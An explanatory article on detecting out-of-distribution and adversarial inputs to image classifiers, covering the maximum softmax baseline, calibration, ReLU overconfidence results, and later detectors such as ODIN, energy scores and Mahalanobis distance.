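# Detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs to deep networks, and how far detection justifies trust

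## What are out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, and how is a detector judged?

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple mathematical functions, called layers, with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through examples. One of its most common uses is classification, in which the network takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Such networks can be very accurate on inputs that resemble their training examples. But they also return a label, often with a high score, for inputs unlike any training example and for inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to cause a mistake. Researchers who work on detection try to catch both kinds of input before anyone relies on the label. Most of their research concerns images.

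### From pixels to a label

CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of small colour images in ten classes, including airplane, bird, dog and truck. A classifier trained on it receives a photograph of a dog as a list of numbers, the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue. Each layer of the network turns the list it receives into a new one. The numbers from a late layer, usually the last before the class scores, are the image's features. Training shapes the features so that images of the same class end up close together, apart from images of other classes.

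From the features the final layer computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one:

softmax score of class *i* = exp(logit *i*) / sum of exp(logit *j*) over all classes *j*

With only three classes and logits of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for truck, the softmax values are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The label is the class with the largest value, here dog. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest change in a logit can change the softmax values a lot. For example, raising the dog logit from 5 to 7 increases dog's softmax value to 98%.

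Softmax divides 100% among the listed classes whatever the image shows, and a standard classifier has no class for "none of these", so the top class's percentage is not a reliable measure of the chance that the label is right. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a network trained on cats and dogs must call an airplane one or the other, and may do so with high confidence if the airplane shares features that separate cats from dogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), and the top-scoring digit received 91% on average.

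Developers measure accuracy on a test set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training. Normally the test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, meaning that the same process, with the same odds, produced both. The measured accuracy applies in later use only if the new inputs come from that distribution too. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the assumption that they do the closed-set assumption, and note that in practice a classifier can meet any type of input.

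### Inputs from a different distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input is drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a new dog photograph from the same source is ID. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. Under the strict definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls in a region where the reference distribution has almost none. The paper's example is a car shown to an animal classifier.

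The car is a case of semantic shift, a change that brings in classes for which the network has no label, so every answer it can give is wrong. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a dog photographed through a smeared lens should still be labelled a dog. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They trace other covariate shifts to faulty sensors, heavier rain or fog than the designers expected, and cars built for American roads but driven in Britain.

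Researchers disagree on whether the blurred dog counts as OOD. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) takes the word "distribution" literally and includes covariate shift in its definition of OOD. Most benchmarks exclude it. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry dog as in-distribution, because a good classifier should recognise it, and score a detector as wrong if it rejects the picture. A detector that flags every blurred image is therefore right to do so under the survey's definition, but raises false alarms on most benchmarks.

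OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data. Its classes are different, such as apples and bottles, but its images are also small photographs of single objects. Their far-OOD images include house numbers, handwritten digits and close-ups of textures, which differ from the training images in both subject and basic image statistics. Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 varied classes, they could not separate near from far by meaning, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. High scores on ImageNet's far-OOD data are therefore less surprising than they look, since those datasets were labelled "far" partly because existing detectors did well on them.

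### Inputs altered by an attacker

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that an attacker has changed slightly, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found the changes by searching for those that most increased the network's error, and saw that the same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images.

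The best-known example is a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, added a faint pattern resembling noise, and got "gibbon" with 99.3%. The two pictures look the same to a person. Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It works out for each pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error on the correct label, then moves every value by the same small amount ε (epsilon) in the harmful direction:

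altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the image)

Such tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. If a score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs and the weights have average size *m*, moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε × *m* × *n*. With 150,000 pixel values, weights averaging 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift is 10.5, more than enough to change the top-scoring class in the softmax example above. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for this to explain why tiny changes can fool them.

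Researchers usually set a limit, ε, on the distance between the original and altered inputs so they can compare attacks and defences on equal terms. Under the most common measure, the maximum norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Digital images typically store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8. Other measures limit the total size of the change instead. Real attackers don't have to stay within any of these limits. Computer-vision systems have misread altered stop signs as speed limit signs, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST.

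The obvious remedy is a network that classifies altered inputs correctly, but a decade of work has only partly achieved this. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 98 hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers on the public leaderboard RobustBench. They averaged 87.49% accuracy on clean images and 53.44% under a standard set of attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The most robust classifier scored 93.6% and 75.28%, so about a quarter of its answers under attack were wrong. These errors are one reason to try detecting attacks as well.

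Adversarial and OOD inputs are easy to confuse because both can produce confident errors. In *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) distinguish them by intent, since an attacker designs an adversarial input to exploit a network's particular weaknesses, while an OOD input exists independently of the network. The altered panda also belongs to a class the network has a label for, and it differs very little from a picture the network classified correctly.

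### A score, a threshold and a rejection

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold to accept or reject the input. The simplest score is the largest softmax value, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Other detectors use the logits, the features, or a separate model. Some authors give high scores to strange inputs and others to familiar ones, but the two conventions differ only by a minus sign. In the examples here, a high score means familiar.

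Choosing a threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. Developers commonly set it using ID data alone. For example, they might score 1,000 held-out ID images and place the threshold so that the 950 highest-scoring images pass. The detector will then reject about 5% of ID inputs in use, as long as those inputs resemble the held-out ones. This method doesn't control how many OOD inputs the detector accepts, because their scores may fall anywhere.

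A classifier combined with a detector becomes a selective classifier, which can decline to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to work published in 1970. They distinguish novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for inputs in a region where the model cannot tell the classes apart. A blurry shape that could be a cat or a dog calls for ambiguity rejection even if the training set contains many such shapes.

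What happens after a rejection depends on the system around the classifier. A hospital can pass the scan to a radiologist, which still saves labour if rejections are few. A vehicle has less time to respond, and Hodge and colleagues list safe fallback mechanisms, human intervention, and later updates to the data and model. In other settings, the system gives no answer. All of these responses have drawbacks, so a detector that rejects half of all inputs is of little use, even if the inputs it accepts are safe.

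### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. If 990 of 1,000 inputs are ID and 10 are OOD, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but detects none of the OOD inputs. Accuracy at a single threshold also depends on both the quality of the score and the chosen trade-off between missed OOD inputs and false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted two measures that cover all thresholds, and researchers have largely kept using them.

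The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs the detector rightly accepts against the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen ID input as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

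Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.5. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD images, and the one at 0.6 scores higher than only the one at 0.5. The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough grading, which they called debatable, in which 80% to 90% is good and anything below 60% fails.

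AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, does. When OOD is the positive class, recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. In the small case, if images are flagged from the lowest score upwards, precision is 1/1 at the first OOD image and 2/3 at the second, because one ID image comes between them. A common way to compute the area is to average these two values, which gives 83%, coincidentally the same as the AUROC. If each ID image is replaced by ten copies, the AUROC stays at 83%, because 50 of 60 pairs are in order. But ten false alarms now precede the second OOD image, so its precision drops to 2/12 and the AUPR falls to 58%. This difference matters to anyone who has to deal with the alarms, and it makes AUPR figures from datasets with different proportions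 of OOD inputs not comparable.

FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only three ID images, the threshold must accept all three, so it is set at 0.6. The OOD image at 0.7 is then accepted and the one at 0.5 is rejected, which gives an FPR@95 of 50%. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, count OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the same five scores, that is one in three, or 33%. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR@95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same one.

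A rate at a stated threshold is more useful for engineering. Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify a false positive rate at a given true positive rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". All of these measures show how well the detector sorts inputs, but they don't show how many of the classifier's labels are correct.

### The hope behind detection

Detection is linked to correctness through a network's accuracy on test data, which applies to inputs from the same distribution. In use, other inputs get mixed in. If a detector removed them, the remaining inputs would resemble the test data, and the measured accuracy might carry over. Bulusu and colleagues say roughly that a trained network should perform reliably on ID inputs and that nobody should trust its predictions on the rest. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep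 Neural Networks*, address correctness more directly. Their "generalization envelope" encloses the inputs that a network classifies reasonably correctly, and they want a detector to decide whether each new input lies inside it.

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of test images, but one in five of the images it receives in use shows something for which it has no label. It gets all of those wrong, so its overall accuracy is 95% of the remaining 80%, or 76%. A perfect detector would reject only the images that have no correct label. Coverage, the share of images the classifier answers, would fall to 80%, and its accuracy on those images would return to 95%, provided they were like the test images.

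Such a figure, if it could be justified, would be quantitative assurance, meaning a stated bound or estimate of the error rate and the conditions under which it holds. Qualitative assurance is evidence that an answer deserves more or less trust, without an error rate.

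## How does Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline work?

In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which every softmax classifier already computes, is enough to identify unreliable answers. They used it for two tasks. In error prediction, the detector must separate the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly from those it gets wrong. In OOD detection, it must separate test inputs from inputs from another source. Both tasks use the same score, with no extra training and no examples of the inputs to reject. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered this simple method as a baseline for more elaborate ones to beat, and it became the field's standard comparison.

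### Working out the score

Suppose a network with three classes gives an input the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives softmax values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.67. A detector with its threshold at 0.8 would reject this input.

If the logits were twice as large, 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials would be 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the MSP would be 0.87. The detector would now accept the input, although the label would be the same because the classes are still in the same order. A network that doubled its logits on every input would therefore be exactly as accurate as before. The MSP depends partly on the scale of the logits, and training can raise that scale without correcting any labels. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*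 (2017) that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss, the quantity that training minimises, by becoming more confident.

Developers can largely avoid this problem by setting the threshold from the scores of held-out inputs, which rise along with the rest. Detection then depends on whether bad inputs score lower than good ones.

### Tests on images, text and speech

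Hendrycks and Gimpel tested error prediction on images with classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The AUROC, which here measures how well the baseline separates correct answers from wrong ones rather than ID inputs from OOD ones, was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. It fell as the classifiers' error rates rose, from 1.7% on MNIST to 21% on CIFAR-100. On text, the AUROC was 82% for judging whether film reviews are positive, about 90% for sorting documents by subject, and 96% for labelling parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*.

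For OOD detection they fed each classifier inputs from elsewhere. A selection of their results:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average MSP on the unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian (random) noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST digits | Typeface characters | 85% | 92% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
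| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
| English speech | The same speech with street noise | 100% | 52% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

MSP could detect the random noise, even though the noise scored 91% on average, because the MNIST classifier gave most real digits an even higher score. But on weblogs, the detector did little better than guessing. Weblog text resembles newswire in style, and Hendrycks and Gimpel marked it as unusually close to the training distribution. The detector also had to judge each word separately, and many words in a blog post could just as easily appear in a newspaper.

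At most moments a speech recogniser outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence, which hides the difference between normal and abnormal recordings. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore left out the blank's logit before computing the softmax. So applying even this simple score can require some knowledge of how a particular network uses its outputs.

### Why rare errors lower the AUPR

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for errors was 93%, but the AUPR, with errors as the positive class, was only 43%. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common errors are, and the classifier mislabels only about 5% of the images.

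Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) later replicated the baseline with a similar network in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* and obtained almost the same figures, an AUROC of 93.2% and an AUPR of 43.4%. A threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers also accepted 33% of the errors. Among 10,000 images with 500 errors, such a threshold would reject 475 correct answers and about 335 wrong ones. Only about 41% of the rejected answers would be wrong, though rejecting images at random would give 5%.

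On CIFAR-100 the AUROC was lower, at 87%, but the AUPR was higher, at 62%, because errors made up a fifth of the answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore listed a random detector's AUPR beside each result. They also asked researchers to report the classifier's accuracy, since a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for errors.

### A ranking that is not a probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that MSP ranks inputs usefully but that nobody should read it as the chance of a correct answer. The property it lacks is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write this as

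P(predicted label = true label | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Expected calibration error measures how far a network's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If one bin has 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and another has 400 with 0.60 and 0.55, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

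Calibration and ranking are separate properties. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and assigns 0.95 confidence to every input is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 50% because every input gets the same score. Halving every MSP would ruin a good classifier's calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

Hendrycks and Gimpel cited an average MSP of 80% on wrong CIFAR-10 answers as evidence that MSP misleads. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that always reports 0.95 and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it also gives 0.95 to its wrong answers. The 91% on noise is stronger evidence, since no digit is the right label for noise. Guo and colleagues tested calibration directly on CIFAR-100. A small network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, but a more accurate 110-layer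 network had an average confidence far above its accuracy.

Their preferred fix, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number *T*, which the developer chooses using held-out labelled data. With *T* = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.87 to 0.67, but the predicted label stays the same, as it does for every input. This often corrects calibration on inputs like the held-out ones, but Zhu and colleagues found that it does not improve error prediction. They also found that some methods that improve calibration during training made error prediction worse. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class somewhat less than 100% confidence, cut the AUROC in their CIFAR-10 test from 93.2% to 85.3%.

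Calibration also depends on the distribution of inputs. Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out data and the test data came from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse when the distribution shifted. This is a problem for any estimate of accuracy based on MSP.

### Adding a reconstruction of the input

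Hendrycks and Gimpel also proposed a second method, to show that other information inside a network could outperform the baseline. They attached a decoder to the classifier, a set of layers that tries to rebuild the input from the classifier's internal activations. They trained the classifier and decoder together on ID data, then froze their weights. Next, they trained further layers, called the abnormality module, to distinguish clean training inputs from distorted copies, using the squared differences between each input and its reconstruction. The module outputs a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how normal the input is.

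On MNIST, the module raised the average AUROC over five kinds of unfamiliar image from 93% to 100%. On speech, it raised the average over Chinese recordings and eight kinds of background noise from 80% to 97%. For car noise alone, AUROC rose from 70% to 98%. The module had trained only on artificial noise, so it had not memorised the test sounds.

MSP did poorly here because the background noise barely harmed the classifier, whose error rate rose only from 29.7% on clean test speech to 30.4% on distorted speech. In the earlier speech test, noise more than doubled the recogniser's errors, and MSP had an AUROC of 97%. The weaker result hardly matters to a user who only wants to avoid wrong answers, since rejecting the noisy recordings would have reduced coverage and left the error rate about the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that it may still matter in practice to know that an input is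 unusual, even if it does not confuse the network much. Detecting errors and detecting unusual inputs, the two tasks they had set, can require different scores.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, confidence increases as inputs move away from the training data in almost every direction.

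Their result concerns networks built with the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any fixed pattern of which units output zero, the network computes each logit with a linear formula, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. There are finitely many such patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own formula.

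Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing number α moves the input outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it, so the moving input cannot leave a region and later return. There are finitely many regions, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there, each logit is α times a fixed slope, plus a constant. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit, and the MSP approaches 1. For example, with slopes of 2, 1 and 0 and constants of zero, the MSP is 0.67 at α = 1, 0.87 at α = 2 and 0.993 at α = 5.

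The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. No threshold on MSP can catch these inputs, and temperature scaling doesn't help, because the logits still grow without limit after division by *T*. Radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training examples, don't have this problem. Their class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

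Pixel values have a maximum, so images cannot be scaled up without limit, and the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues still tried the construction, multiplying random noise images until a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range. After the researchers forced these values back into range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

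Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to inputs in which only one feature grows, such as a single extreme measurement in a patient's record. They proved that the MSP then settles at a fixed value, so that moving the input still further away makes no difference to it. The same holds for three other measures of uncertainty that people compute from several networks, or from several randomised runs of one network:

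- predictive entropy, which is high if the averaged prediction is spread evenly over the classes
- class variance, which is high if the predictions differ
- mutual information, which is meant to isolate the uncertainty about the network's own weights

For a single network, under a slightly stronger condition, the fixed value is full confidence in one class. For a group of networks, it may also be a high level of uncertainty, if their predictions differ. The proof assumes that every logit in the final region changes as the feature grows. This assumption fails, for example, where a boundary between classes runs parallel to that feature's axis.

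Some remedies change the network itself. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replaced fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights and proved that this curbs overconfidence. In a follow-up the same year, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, they reported that such networks can still be overconfident far from the training data, and added a component that makes them maximally uncertain there.

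It is less clear how far the theorems carry over to networks without ReLUs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's image classifiers used the GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU. Ulmer and Cinà left that case open, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) has since measured a GELU network whose output diverges on both sides of the data. Many networks also use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such step keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the data, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. But a bounded output can still give a confident prediction, since logits of 10, 5 and 0 produce an MSP of 99.3%.

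### Why the score works on most test sets anyway

Softmax confidence can grow without good reason, yet the baseline reaches AUROCs above 90%. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that magnified inputs are the obvious outliers in a two-dimensional diagram but a poor model of unfamiliar images. The layers of a trained network respond to whatever separates the training classes. An unrelated image contains little of this, or contains it in odd combinations, so its features are weaker and its logits are closer together. When they fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a digit classifier, the patterns it classified most confidently contained digit-like shapes.

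Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar tendency on eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that prediction gives every class the same probability. Adversarial inputs were among the exceptions.

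Pearce and colleagues also examined why softmax scores fall short of perfect detection. Across five image collections, the entropy of the softmax values, a close relative of MSP, had an average AUROC of 88.4%. They attributed 4.2 points of the shortfall to the softmax layer, including unfamiliar images that fall in its high-confidence regions, and the other 7.4 points to unfamiliar images whose features coincide with those of training images. No score computed from those features could separate the two. So on ordinary test sets, the softmax layer's high confidence on unfamiliar images seems to be a smaller problem than the overlap in features.

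Those averages are over images chosen without regard to their scores. Hein and colleagues also searched near noise images for versions that a CIFAR-10 classifier would label with high confidence. Average confidence on these images rose to 100%, and the AUROC of MSP fell to 3.5%, meaning that nearly all of them scored higher than real photographs.

### The standard comparison

Hendrycks and Gimpel asked later researchers to compute MSP on their own classifiers instead of comparing against the 2016 figures. This kept the baseline usable as networks changed. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration, still calls it the simplest and most widely used baseline for OOD detection.

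Later scores beat MSP at OOD detection, but it is much harder to beat at error prediction. In the ImageNet comparison of OOD detection in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), MSP has an average AUROC of 81.6%, against 87.2% for a method called ReAct. For error prediction, Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 20 scores on 77 shifted versions of the ImageNet test. With their main network, MSP had an average AUROC of 85.4% and ReAct 77.1%. Only their own method, which combines MSP with a distance between features, did better than MSP, by less than a tenth of a point. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) also found that popular OOD detection methods generally made it harder to separate wrong answers from right ones.

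Shin and Kim also describe what MSP leaves out. Their main network represents each image by 768 features, which MSP reduces to one number. For any image, the features can change slightly in 767 independent directions with almost no effect on that number. An image can therefore have features that are unusual for its predicted class and still get a high MSP.

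## What do later detectors read from a trained classifier?

Most later detectors are post-hoc, meaning they leave the trained classifier unchanged. They compute a different score from information that MSP discards, such as the overall size of the logits or the features behind them. One practical reason for their popularity, according to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), is that the best classifiers were trained on very large datasets, some of them not public, so most users cannot retrain them to suit a detector. A smaller group of methods changes the training by showing the network examples of what it should reject.

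### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN keeps the softmax score but makes two changes before computing it.

One change is to divide the logits by a large temperature *T*, often 1,000. This can change which of two inputs has the higher MSP. Logits of 6, 3 and 0 give an MSP of 0.950, while logits of 4, 0 and 0 give 0.965. With *T* = 1,000 the values become 0.33433 and 0.33422, so the order reverses. At such a high temperature the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit lies above the average logit, which is 3 for the first input and 2.67 for the second.

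The other change is to the image itself:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of log MSP with respect to the image)

ODIN reverses the fast gradient sign method by changing each pixel value slightly to raise the score of the label the network already predicts. Liang and colleagues found that this change tends to raise the score more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between their scores. The detector classifies the image, computes the gradient, alters the image, classifies it again and compares the new score with the threshold. The gradient and the second classification make ODIN considerably slower than MSP.

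The best-known test used a DenseNet (a type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, with crops from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as the OOD images. ODIN cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. On the same test with a Wide ResNet, it cut FPR@95 only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

Liang and colleagues chose *T* and ε using 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset they tested. They reported that it hardly mattered which OOD images they used. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues still considered such tuning too lenient, and excluded methods that rely on it from their comparison in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019). ODIN's results are now mainly of historical interest because simpler scores soon matched them without tuning.

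### The size of the logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the softmax values as they were, so MSP cannot distinguish these two inputs:

| Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.98 | 5 | −5.02 |
| 10, 6, 5 | 0.98 | 10 | −10.02 |

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using the largest logit as the score because many classes in datasets like ImageNet look alike. Suppose a clear photograph of a dog gets logits of 10 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for a third class. The largest logit is 10, but the MSP is only about 0.5, so a detector that uses MSP might reject the photograph even though only the breed is uncertain.

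With a classifier for 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. Most of this gain came from computer-generated blobs and close-ups of textures. On photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, much closer to the training data, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes look less alike, the average rose from 90.08% to 90.22%. The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can give an image several labels at once, such as "person" and "bicycle". Softmax makes the probabilities of all labels add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others, and applying it to such a classifier reduced AUROC by 19.6% in one test.

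The energy score uses all the logits:

energy = −log(sum of exp(logit *j*) over all classes *j*)

For logits of 5, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1. Their sum is 152.1, whose natural logarithm is 5.02, so the energy is −5.02. A low energy marks an input as familiar. The name comes from physics, where a similar formula gives the free energy of a system. The largest logit usually dominates the sum, which makes the energy close to the negative of that logit.

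Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used an identity to explain what is wrong with MSP:

log MSP = largest logit + energy

The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the sum of the largest logit and the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so the two partly cancel. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Using energy instead of MSP reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, slightly better than ODIN's 35.7%. The energy score needs no tuning, no training data and almost no computation. Average AUROC improved much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number datasets.

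Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training images by raising the logit of the correct class, but the usual training loss does not directly control the level of the logits. The loss depends only on the softmax values, which stay the same when a constant is added to all of an image's logits. Energy therefore works only if the network happens to produce larger logits for familiar inputs. On the 44 ImageNet classifiers that Müller and Hein tested, energy was on average no better than MSP, and its FPR@95 ranged from 23% to 96%.

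Energy does not solve the problem of magnified inputs either. In the earlier example with slopes of 2, 1 and 0, the energy falls from −2.4 at α = 1 to −10.0 at α = 5, so the more distant input again looks more familiar.

### Mahalanobis distance

Like MSP, the other logit scores don't respond to feature changes that cancel out in the final layer. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting the logits. A detector that uses the features directly can pick up these changes.

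Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Their method first computes the average features of each class, μ. It then computes one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, a table of how widely each feature varies around its class average and how the features vary together. For a new input with features *f*, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class is

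distance² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

The score is the distance to the nearest class, with a minus sign so that high means familiar.

A case with two features shows what the covariance does. Suppose a class has its average at (0, 0), both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. For an input with features *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

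distance² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36

The point (1, 1) gets 0.4/0.36 = 1.1, and the point (1, −1) gets 3.6/0.36 = 10. The two points are at the same straight-line distance from the average, and neither has an unusual value for either feature. But the second combines a high value of one feature with a low value of the other, which is rare in this class.

The Mahalanobis distance makes most sense if each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of features and all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues pointed out that the correct class probabilities then take exactly the form of a softmax classifier. They inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian, but this is suggestive at best because other distributions can lead to the same form. They also found that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest average was about as accurate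 as softmax. This shows that the averages are well separated, but it is little evidence of the clouds' shape. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reported that a version of the distance that ignores the classes detects OOD inputs just as well.

The full 2018 detector also altered the input slightly, as ODIN does, and combined distances from several layers. These additions produced most of the improvement over MSP. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as OOD images, MSP had an FPR@95 of 67.5% and the plain Mahalanobis distance 45.5%. Altering the input reduced the Mahalanobis distance's rate to 7.7%, and adding the other layers reduced it to 3.6%.

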